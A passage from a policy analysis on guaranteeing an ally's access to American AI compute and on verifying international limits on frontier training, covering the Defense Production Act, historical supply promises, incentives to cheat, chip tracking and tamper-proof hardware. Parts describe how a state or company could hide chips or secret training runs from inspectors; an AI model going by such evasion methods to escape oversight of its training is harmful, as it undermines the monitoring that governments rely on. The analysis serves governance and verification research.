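The government could also rent the 100 megawatts itself and resell them to Japan. The cloud company would have an ordinary customer paying the market price, and Japan would have a contract with the United States instead of with a company. The Defense Production Act allows purchases "for Government use or resale", and Dodge thinks AI chips would probably qualify. But the purchase would have to support America's own industrial base, so government lawyers would need to explain how serving Japan did that. They could cite some precedent from April 2026, when President Trump justified spending on natural gas partly by the need to ensure "allied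 energy security", according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

Money is a bigger problem. If 100 megawatts of computing rents for $100 million a month, the full ten years would cost $12 billion. Congress must pass a law to authorize any purchase under the Defense Production Act above $50 million, or two weeks' rent, though the president can waive this rule in an emergency or to avert a severe shortage. The act's fund can carry over at most $750 million from year to year, enough for seven and a half months. Congress added $1 billion in 2025, but Roll Call lists energy projects that could take up to $592 million of it. Japan would presumably repay the money, but the US government would first need authority to commit it.

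The Pentagon already sells many weapons to allies this way, buying them from the manufacturer and reselling them. Its standard terms let it cancel or suspend a sale before delivery in unusual circumstances if the US national interest requires it. In July 2025 the Pentagon told Switzerland that the Patriot air-defence systems it had ordered in 2022 would arrive late because Ukraine needed them more. In June 2026 the US government used the Defense Production Act to rebuild weapons stocks that its war with Iran had run down, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). If its own forces ran short of compute, Washington would probably put their needs ahead of foreign customers', as it can with weapons.

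The Defense Production Act can also help to pay for capacity abroad. Congress has allowed businesses in certain foreign countries to count as domestic sources for this purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. The countries are Canada, Britain and Australia, so Congress would have to add Japan before Japanese businesses could qualify.

### What can override the promise

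A priority rating does not replace an export licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs both systems, so it could give Japan priority and then forbid the company to serve it. Congress could prevent this by exempting the promised capacity from export licensing. The United States eased some controls for Britain and Australia in 2024 under AUKUS, the three countries' defence pact. But companies still worry about harsh penalties for small mistakes, according to *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026).

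The government can also use priority powers against foreign customers. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act against the mask maker 3M. The company said the administration had asked it to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. A few days later, the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks, mainly from China, and could continue the exports. Canada kept its masks because the United States could get more from elsewhere, which might not be possible with AI chips in a worldwide shortage.

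In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of a defence bill. The Act would have made chip makers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Congress dropped it from the final bill. It would not have affected Japan, but a future Congress could write a broader rule. State law can also interrupt access to compute. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut power to large new data centres in an emergency, regardless of what the federal government has promised their customers.

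Congress could override a treaty by passing a new statute. The Supreme Court held in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) that when a treaty and a statute conflict, American courts apply the later one. Japan would still have a claim under international law, but the cloud company would have to obey the new statute. A contract with the US government offers somewhat more protection, because the government may have to pay if it breaks one. In 2000 the Supreme Court ordered it to refund $156 million to two oil companies after a new statute led it to break their offshore leases. In a similar case, Japan could expect to receive money rather than access to the chips, and only years after it had needed them.

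The president might also declare a national emergency and freeze foreign property or block transactions with foreigners. Treaties usually allow this. The main world trade agreement lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in war or another international emergency. If the compute agreement had the same clause, the United States could withdraw access in the situation Japan was worried about. Japan would do better to insist on a list of specific emergencies and a rule for sharing whatever compute was left.

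### Four earlier promises

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. A second agreement, in September 1944, provided for full collaboration to continue after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes, until both sides agreed to stop. Both agreements were secret, and Congress did not know their terms when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear information with foreign countries. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if he had known about the Quebec agreement. Britain, which had sent many of its best scientists to America, decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also developed a hydrogen bomb.

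The second promise failed because of scarcity. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission enriched nearly all the uranium for reactors in the non-communist world. By mid-1974 it had sold all the future capacity of its three plants, so in July it stopped signing new contracts. It also told some foreign customers, including Brazil, that contracts they thought firm were now conditional. Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed in 1975 to supply reactors and enrichment technology.

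Europe was already trying to reduce its dependence on the United States. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and France had founded a rival venture, Eurodif, with several partners in 1973. The American halt made both ventures look like sound investments. Eurodif's plant opened in 1979, and the United States never recovered its near-monopoly. Joint ownership did not guarantee supply either. Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif in 1975 but never received any enriched uranium from it.

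In the third case, a private company carried out the government's promise. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads, diluted into reactor fuel, over 20 years. It gave the job to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company that it sold to private investors in July 1998. USEC also enriched uranium itself, so each Russian shipment competed with its own plants. When market prices fell below what USEC was paying Russia, it lost money on the agreement, and in 1999 it considered pulling out.

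The deal survived because both governments repeatedly intervened. Russia suspended deliveries during a dispute over payment for the natural uranium in the fuel, and Congress provided $325 million to help settle it. In 2002 they approved a new price formula tied to the market. The last shipment reached the United States on schedule in December 2013, by which time the programme had used up the equivalent of 20,000 warheads. USEC filed for bankruptcy three months later. A government that relied on a cloud company to serve Japan should expect the company's interests to change, and should have money and a replacement provider ready.

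The fourth promise was to share oil. In November 1974, a year after the Arab oil embargo, 16 industrial countries signed the International Energy Program. If the group lost at least 7% of its oil supply, members would cut their consumption and share the remaining oil according to a formula. A single country that lost more than 7% could also claim help. Since private companies owned most of the oil, Congress passed a law in 1975 that let the president order them to take part. The law also gave companies a defence if a customer sued them for diverting its oil under the programme.

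The International Energy Agency's oil-sharing programme is the best legal model for sharing compute, but it is untested. Sweden asked for oil under the programme in 1979, after the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies, but the members did not activate the sharing scheme then or in any later crisis. They have preferred to release oil from their reserves. Countries cannot build up similar reserves of compute, because unused computing time cannot be saved. The closest equivalent is a stock of chips on the ally's own soil.

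The two promises that failed did so despite public ownership. The US government controlled the atomic secrets it withheld from Britain, and it owned the enrichment plants from which it turned foreign customers away. The Russian uranium deal ran to completion, with a private company in charge for 15 of its 20 years. Four cases are too few to settle whether public ownership makes such promises more reliable, but they give Japan no reason to want the US government to nationalise the data centre.

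The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, opens the US Energy Department's supercomputers and laboratories to outside partners. Sofi notes that all 24 organisations with agreements that December were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Britain and Australia got only a vague sentence about possible collaboration. Sofi proposes giving both countries agreements like the companies', which would approve agreed defence research in advance and require that Congress be notified of very large requests.

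### Ten per cent of a gigawatt

Suppose a cyberattack on the grid halves the Indiana site's power for six months, leaving 500 megawatts of computing. Japan claims the 100 megawatts it was promised, and private customers hold contracts for another 900. The US government makes no claim in the milder version of the crisis, but in the severe version it wants all 500 megawatts for its armed forces and cyber defence.

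| Arrangement | Japan's computing in the mild crisis (megawatts) | Japan's computing in the severe crisis (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain contract | 50 | 0 |
| Priority in statute, behind US defence orders | 100 | 0 |
| Priority in statute, equal to US defence orders | 100 | 83 |
| Japanese-owned chips at the site | 50 | 50, or 0 if the US government requisitions them |
| Chips and model weights in Japan | 100 | 100 |

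Under a plain contract, Japan is one customer among many. Under American sales law, a seller of goods who can't fill every order is expected to share fairly among its customers. The table assumes that the contract has a similar rule, so everyone gets half of what they ordered. The company might instead sell Japan's share to someone who offers twice the price, and pay damages later. In the severe crisis, the US government places a rated order for all the company's compute, and neither Japan nor the private customers can sue the company for obeying it.

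A statutory priority right always puts Japan ahead of the private customers, who share 400 megawatts in the mild crisis. Whether Japan also ranks ahead of, equal to or behind the US government depends on how Congress words the statute. In the severe crisis, Japan gets nothing if US defence orders come first, as a DX order would today. If the two rank equally and split the 500 available megawatts in proportion to their claims, which total 600, Japan gets 83 and the US government 417. Congress would find that hard to accept, since American forces would lose computing to a foreign customer in wartime.

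If Japan owns a tenth of the chips, the private customers have no claim to them. But the chips still depend on the site's power, and in both crises half of them lose it. In the severe crisis, the US government could also requisition the rest if Congress had authorized it. In August 1917, it requisitioned large ships under construction in American yards, including 15 for Norwegian owners. Norway won about $12 million in arbitration in 1922, but it had gone without the ships for the rest of the war.

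Chips in Japan, loaded with a model's weights, would keep running through both crises. The Indiana site would then start with only 900 megawatts, so 450 would be left for the private customers or the US government. This protects Japan only if nobody in America can switch the model off. Washington could still order a shutdown if the software needs daily permission from the developer's servers to run, or if an American company runs the data centre. Japan would need its own operator, its own copy of the weights and a stock of spare parts, and its model would slowly fall behind the latest ones.

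Allies are already trying parts of this design. Australia and Amazon are building a cloud for top-secret work, and Sofi says it should be running in 2027. The servers will be in Australia, but the country will still depend on an American supplier.

### What the owner pays and the host risks

The arrangements that protect Japan best generally cost the owner or the United States more:

| Arrangement | Cost to the owner | Security risk to the United States |
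|---|---|---|
| Plain contract | Small, since it can drop Japan and pay damages | Low, since it can cut off access at any time |
| Priority in statute | Up to $100 million a month in a shortage, and some angry customers | Low for secrets, but less computing in an emergency |
| Japanese-owned chips at the site | The profit on renting out a tenth of the site | Moderate, with foreign equipment and perhaps staff in the building |
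| Chips and model weights in Japan | A second site to build and secure, unless Japan pays | High, since it cannot take back a stolen or copied model |

The $100 million figure is based on the market price doubling in the shortage while Japan pays the old price. Over six months, the owner would forgo $600 million. If Congress let the owner charge Japan the market price, the owner would lose very little, though its other customers might still leave once they learned that Japan had priority. Companies would probably accept a priority right more readily if the US government covered the difference in price.

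If Japan owned the chips, it would take on some of the cloud company's financial risk. The company would earn a fee for space, power and maintenance instead of the full rent, but it would need less capital and would not be left with outdated hardware. The main worry is espionage. Lawfare warns that sharing a building gives an adversary more opportunity to tamper with equipment, and recommends screening staff and checking hardware before it enters the building. A Japanese government tenant is a smaller risk than an unknown company, but spies could still try to get in through one of its suppliers.

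A site in Japan would be outside the reach of American regulators, but it would need protection from attack as well as theft. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* expects adversaries to take more interest in data centres as a way to harm their rivals. In a war over Taiwan, missiles might be a greater threat to the chips in Japan than action by the US Commerce Department. Japan could spread the chips over several sites, but that would cost more.

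The host also gives up influence. With ordinary online access, Washington can monitor, slow or end the ally's use. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes "benefit-sharing", which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from "power-sharing", which substantially strengthens the recipient. It classes unmonitored access to America's best models as power-sharing. The ally worries about the host's influence. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that a powerful country could use access to pressure weaker ones into policies they would otherwise reject.

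The United States has tended to accept data centres abroad when it trusts the safeguards. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, supports building them with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates under security measures that would keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute. It also suggests offering countries useful AI applications so that they feel less need for frontier chips of their own. That might satisfy a government that wants better public services, but not one that fears another order like June's.

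Japan could reduce the burden on everyone by asking for less. If its hospitals, power companies and armed forces needed only 20 of the 100 megawatts to get through a crisis, it could keep 20 at home and rent the other 80 under a plain contract. The site in Japan would then be a fifth of the size, and essential services would keep running even in the severe crisis. The model there could also be one or more generations old, which *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests as a way to limit what the host gives away. An older model would be good enough for most hospital work, but less useful for defending Japan's power grid against hackers with a newer one.

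## Would the foreign power have reason to believe the guarantee?

If the United States cut off the computing it had promised Japan, Japan would know within minutes, because its programs would stop. But if an American company secretly trained a model above an agreed ceiling, China might not find out until somebody used the model. Both governments would also wonder whether a later president would keep a promise that had become expensive or stood in the way of a decisive lead.

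### Why a promise that both sides want can fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) explains how, when no higher authority can enforce a settlement, the commitment problem can prevent even two governments that understand each other perfectly from reaching one.

One of Fearon's examples is a pair of gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet again doesn't make the promise more credible, because the victim of the first betrayal will not be alive to retaliate. A government that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner permanent dominance is in much the same position.

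A coming shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose the United States and China divide something worth 1 unit a year, and both value each year at 90% of the year before, which makes the whole future worth 10. If they fought a war for all of it today, each would have an even chance of winning and would lose 2 units to the fighting whatever the outcome. Fighting is worth 3 to China (half of 10, minus 2), while a permanent even split is worth 5 to each country.

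Now suppose that superintelligence will raise the American chance of winning to 90% next year. From then on, fighting would be worth −1 to China, so the United States could take everything without provoking a war. Even if China received the whole unit this year, it would get only 1 in total. China therefore does better to fight now, although both countries would prefer the even split to a war.

Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all three kinds of commitment problem that Fearon described. Few shifts could be larger or faster than the arrival of superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the prospect of this shift creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. A frightened government might also choose something short of war, such as sabotage or a secret project of its own.

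One remedy Fearon noted is for the rising country to give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were sometimes willing to let their rivals gain some too. The equivalent for AI might be to put chips in the other country, where a later president could not easily take them back.

### When cheating does not pay

A simple rule shows why promises become less believable as superintelligence approaches. A government does better to keep its promise if the gain from breaking it is less than

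q × V × δ/(1 − δ)

Here q is the chance that the other side detects the breach in time to respond, V is the yearly value of the deal to the government that might cheat, and δ is the weight that government gives next year compared with this one. The last factor adds up the weights of all future years, assuming a detected breach ends the deal for good. With q = 0.8, V = 10 and δ = 0.9, the deal deters any breach worth up to 72 to that government. If δ falls to 0.5, the deal deters only breaches worth up to 8.

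The discount factor δ can fall even if leaders become no more impatient, because a ceiling on training is worth little to a country once somebody has built superintelligence. If there is a 44% chance of that each year, a δ of 0.9 drops to about 0.5. The gain from cheating also rises as superintelligence gets closer, because a secret project has less work left to do.

Certain detection would not solve this by itself. At a δ of 0.5, raising q from 0.8 to 1 lifts the limit only from 8 to 10. But the rule assumes that the cheater keeps the gain after the other side finds out. If inspectors can stop a forbidden training run before it finishes, the cheater gains only when they miss it, and the limit becomes the earlier figure divided by 1 − q:

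| Chance of detection, q | Largest gain deterred if the cheater keeps the model, δ = 0.9 | The same, δ = 0.5 | Largest gain deterred if detection stops the run, δ = 0.9 | The same, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 72 | 8 | 360 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 85.5 | 9.5 | 1,710 | 190 |

When superintelligence is close, stopping a run early is worth far more than punishing it afterwards. At a site as large as Colossus 2, only automatic equipment would be fast enough to stop a run in time. For a guarantee of access, q is already close to 1, but an ally may have no way to punish the United States for a breach, especially if the ally supplies nothing that American companies need.

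Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, used a different model, in which a breach sets off an unrestricted race. They gave the deal a value of 1, victory in the race 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. If the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country gains by cheating only if it is at least 74% sure of winning after cheating first. They think fast detection would keep the odds much closer to even.

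The result depends heavily on the inputs. If victory is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold drops to 56%. If the chance of catastrophe is one in three, even a country certain to win a victory worth 1.5 gains nothing by cheating. Aarne and Petrie based their 10% chance of catastrophe partly on a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, half of whom put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. A president whose experts had just made a breakthrough might put the chance of victory at 90% and the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and would then be tempted to cheat.

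### The company's own reasons to cheat

If private companies own the compute, China also has to worry about them, because a company might not want to keep the treaty even if the US government does. The same rule applies to the company, with profits in place of national advantage. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from permitted work and would lose its licence if inspectors caught it cheating. With a q of 0.8 and a δ of 0.9, a secret training run would have to be worth more than $72 billion to tempt it.

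A fine would do little to deter a developer that expects to go bankrupt next year, because the developer has almost nothing to lose. Governments would need other penalties for these companies, such as prison for executives or a large deposit that the company forfeits if it breaks the rules.

The risk also grows with the number of companies. If each of five developers has a 2% chance of cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one cheats is about 10% in one year and 64% over ten. The treaty could survive a breach if the US government punished the company and deleted the model, but China might doubt that it would. Officials might be slow to investigate a company whose secret model had put the United States ahead. A rule like the one in the Outer Space Treaty, which holds a state responsible for its companies, could even give them a reason to cover up the breach.

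### How private ownership affects trust

Private owners can undermine a guarantee without hiding anything. They can lobby Congress to loosen the rules, or move to a country outside the agreement. A developer that rents its chips would need to move only its staff and model files.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a customer turned away by one cloud company can divide the work among others, so the companies would have to compare records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests auditing how much computing each cloud company provides to its customers, though it rates this as relatively invasive. The paper is about export controls, but describes them as a chance to test methods for later international agreements.

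Companies leave evidence that a secret state project might not. Nvidia records what it sells, Amazon records what it buys, and lenders keep lists of collateral. Anyone hiding a large purchase would have to falsify all of these records consistently. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. A government can demand records that Epoch AI cannot see, though Aarne and Petrie warn that it could also make companies falsify them.

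Competitors have a reason to report one another, since a company that obeys the ceiling may lose customers to one that does not. In June 2026, a report from Amazon led to the US order against Anthropic's Fable 5. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of the developers that depend on them.

Employees can also talk, and five of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would protect whistleblowers. But people who work on a secret state project may go to prison if they speak out, so outsiders may have to rely on luck. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the truth came out when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

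Lawsuits between companies in American courts can also expose a breach, because both sides have to hand over internal documents. A state project would face fewer lawsuits and could often keep its documents secret on national security grounds.

Private ownership thus makes it easier for a company to cheat against its government's wishes, but harder for the government to cheat in secret. If China mainly distrusts the US government, it has some reason to prefer that Amazon rather than the Pentagon own the New Carlisle data centre. Much of that advantage would disappear if the government classified the work, because employees and rivals could no longer speak freely about it.

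### What Beijing can promise

A Chinese leader could probably make companies obey a treaty faster than an American president could. The Cairo Review lists tools including cybersecurity reviews, data rules, mandatory model registration, Communist Party channels and direct administrative instructions. A Chinese company would have little chance of overturning an important order in court, whereas Amazon could contest a warrant or a new ceiling for years.

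Beijing has reasons to use this power sparingly. China's best AI companies depend on engineers who could leave and on enough freedom to experiment. Heavy state control could make these companies fall behind, according to The Cairo Review. Beijing also has less control over computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Washington could check much of that computing through the owners of the foreign data centres.

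Beijing's power to order a company to stop training also gives Washington reason to doubt the guarantee, because Beijing could order the company to continue in secret. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work and keep it confidential. An engineer who objected could not count on a free press or independent courts, so the company's records and statements from its staff would be weaker evidence than in the United States.

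The United States would therefore want more physical inspection in China than China would need in the United States. The Soviet Union's secrecy caused a similar imbalance in the Cold War. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States pressed for inspections because it thought its own openness put it at a disadvantage, and the Soviet Union resisted. China might accept equal numbers of inspectors in each country, but it would give up more secrecy than the United States would.

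China has its own doubts about the independence of American companies. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic as proof that the US government would not let a company's values override national security. They drew the same lesson from the Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI companies are as deeply involved with their own armed forces, but American analysts often treat them as effectively nationalised.

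### When inspection is itself a danger

A country may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman model two rivals, one of which might arm in secret. A treaty between them needs enough monitoring to deter cheating. But if the inspectors learn too much, their government may gain more from using the information in an attack or an arms race than from keeping the treaty.

If monitoring revealed only whether a country was complying, the rivals could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. When monitoring reveals much more, one side may need more of it than the other can safely accept. Arms control then fails, even though both sides would be better off with it. Imminent superintelligence makes a deal harder to reach because it increases the temptation to cheat, and therefore the amount of monitoring needed.

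Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq, the Cold War and the years between the world wars. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but still obstructed inspectors who wanted to enter Saddam's palaces and question his security service. The United States was then trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections that would have revealed how few military supplies it had. The great powers did limit large warships, because spies could easily count them.

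The most valuable secret in a data centre may be the model itself, and monitoring equipment that can reach it could give spies a way to steal it. Inspectors would also see how the site gets its power and cooling, which would help a saboteur. Plan A uses such weaknesses through mutually assured compute destruction, but a country much more exposed than its rival would have little reason to agree.

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections are least risky when civilian companies own the sites, the sites have no security role and a free press already reports on the country. This favours leaving American data centres in private hands, since a nationalised project would probably share its buildings with military work. But private sites can also be used for military work. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese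 networks. The US government would be very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors to the data centre that ran the model.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that governments want to limit military uses of a technology without losing its civilian benefits, which is a particular problem for general-purpose chips. An article in *War on the Rocks* argues, more optimistically, that rivals can agree on arms control even when relations are tense, and that people often misunderstand what happens after a violation.

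### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of registered chips, bringing newly made chips into the system, and finding hidden chips. They consider the search for hidden chips the most likely to fail, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. An automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all the smaller ones.

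Whether a small hidden site matters depends on the training ceiling. The times below assume the chips run at half their rated peak. The proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would require permission for training above the higher ceiling, 10^27 operations.

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Power (megawatts) | Would satellites find the site if nobody disguised it? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
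|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | Yes | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 | In most cases | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | Seldom | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 | Almost never | 4 months | 320 years |

Under the low ceiling, a cluster that almost nobody could find would break the treaty in four months. Under the high ceiling, only a site large enough to show up on satellite images could do so within a few years. A high ceiling is therefore much easier to verify, and it burdens private owners less. Those advantages would not justify it if models below the ceiling were already dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that, if a country actively disguised its sites, nobody could fully rule out a hidden one with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

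Better training methods would require lowering the compute ceiling over time, so some governments might also want to restrict research on those methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions. These checks could be even more intrusive for a private developer than a limit on computing, because inspectors would need to know what its scientists were working on.

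New chips are easier to track because few factories make them and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A registry could number each chip at the factory and record its owner and location until it is destroyed. Inspectors would learn little else about the owner's business.

Inspectors could also check where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need a few dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million over several years.

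### Checking the work without reading it

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to learn what the chips are doing without learning how the company builds its models. One method is to check a sample of the work that a company declares:

1. The company declares a training run and saves copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals.
2. It gives inspectors a short code calculated from each copy. The code reveals nothing useful about the model, but no longer matches if anyone alters the copy.
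3. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, and a computer that both sides trust repeats that part of the training.
4. The computer reports only whether the results match.

If 5% of the intervals were false, a random check of 60 would catch at least one of them 95% of the time. The trusted computer could be what Harack and colleagues call a mutually verified data centre, whose equipment both countries have examined, possibly on neutral ground. Inspectors would also have to account for all the time the chips were running, since a company could declare one training run honestly and never mention another.

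A simpler approach is to make some sites suitable only for inference. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a much smaller group can usually run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips without reading customers' questions. Amazon could keep selling inference from such a site but could no longer use it for training. The limits may also become less effective. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) using chips on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections, although those models are small by frontier standards.

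*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the rules into the chip's housing. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through a second processor. This processor would count the operations in a training run and combine its count with those from other chips. The system could then certify that training a model took fewer than 10^24 operations without revealing the exact number, the code or the data. It could also halt a run that exceeded the limit.

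A sealed enclosure would protect both processors. If anyone tried to open it, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its statements, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip. The enclosure would in effect replace a neutral inspector, since rival governments cannot agree on one.

Both governments would still have to trust the housing. Aarne and Petrie suggest publishing the design, or using two security processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take random samples from the factory. If they examined one device in every thousand, their sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one tampered device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000.

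### What is ready

None of this would help a president who had to sign a treaty next month. Ansari assessed 20 hardware measures in April 2026 and found that those a treaty most needs are the least developed:

| Measure | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Usable now | They take a lot of staff and cannot watch continuously |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | They leave out chips that companies run for themselves |
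| Recognising training from power and network use | Usable now if the owner cooperates | Nobody has tested it systematically against disguised work |
| Chip registry | A few years of engineering | It does not find chips that somebody has already hidden |
| Proof that a declared training run is genuine | Needs research | No method is yet both efficient and provably secure |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
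| Off switches inside the chip | Needs research | Whoever controls them gains great power over other countries |
| Joint approval of each run with several governments' digital keys | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to manage the keys |

Even the usable measures have limits. In tests, software that analysed power and network use recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. If it wrongly flagged 5% of permitted jobs, a data centre running 1,000 of them a day would set off 50 false alarms daily. Inspectors who investigated every alarm would see a great deal of private business and might miss a real violation among the false alarms.

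Existing security hardware also has a mixed record. Nvidia's H100 can already sign statements about the software it runs, but the versions of this feature that Ansari reviewed did not cover work spread across many chips, which is how frontier models are trained. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel's processors. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for seals that show if they have been opened, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, rather than seals that nobody can break. Inspectors would still have to visit to check them.

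Ansari cites an estimate that operation counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. The total, five and a half to eight years, is too long for a president who expects superintelligence in three. By contrast, Harack and colleagues judge that countries could already verify an agreement to pool their resources in a joint project, because the members can see how the project uses the resources. Shared ownership therefore has an advantage in the next few years, at least among countries willing to run a project together.

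Until the hardware is ready, the most reliable way to show that a chip is not training a model is to switch it off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off without seeing any code, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other checks leave doubt. But this is the most expensive method for Amazon, because it would lose its inference income too. Companies that want to keep their data centres running under a treaty therefore have a reason to pay for better monitoring before anyone signs one.

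### One lock for two promises

The same housing could make a guarantee of access more believable. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could send an encrypted model to approved chips in another country. The foreign government could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not withdraw it. An ally such as Japan would then be safe from an order like the one in June 2026, and the United States would worry less about theft.

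A guarantee of limits works best if chips need regular permission to keep running. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners might have to install an update about every three months, which would let governments tighten the rules or repair a flaw. But if Washington had to approve each update, it could shut down Japan's chips by not approving one. Aarne and Petrie consider letting a single government extend the old rules, but that government might secretly use the extension to avoid new limits. Requiring a majority would reduce both risks, though two members of a group of three could still act together against the third.

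Aarne and Petrie also propose basic rules that a chip would follow if its permission expired. Japan's chips could then keep running the models they already had but could not train powerful new ones, which would satisfy both Japan and China. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. For some years, therefore, an ally that wanted secure access would need chips that no foreign government could switch off, and China would have to rely on inspectors to check that those chips were not training anything forbidden.
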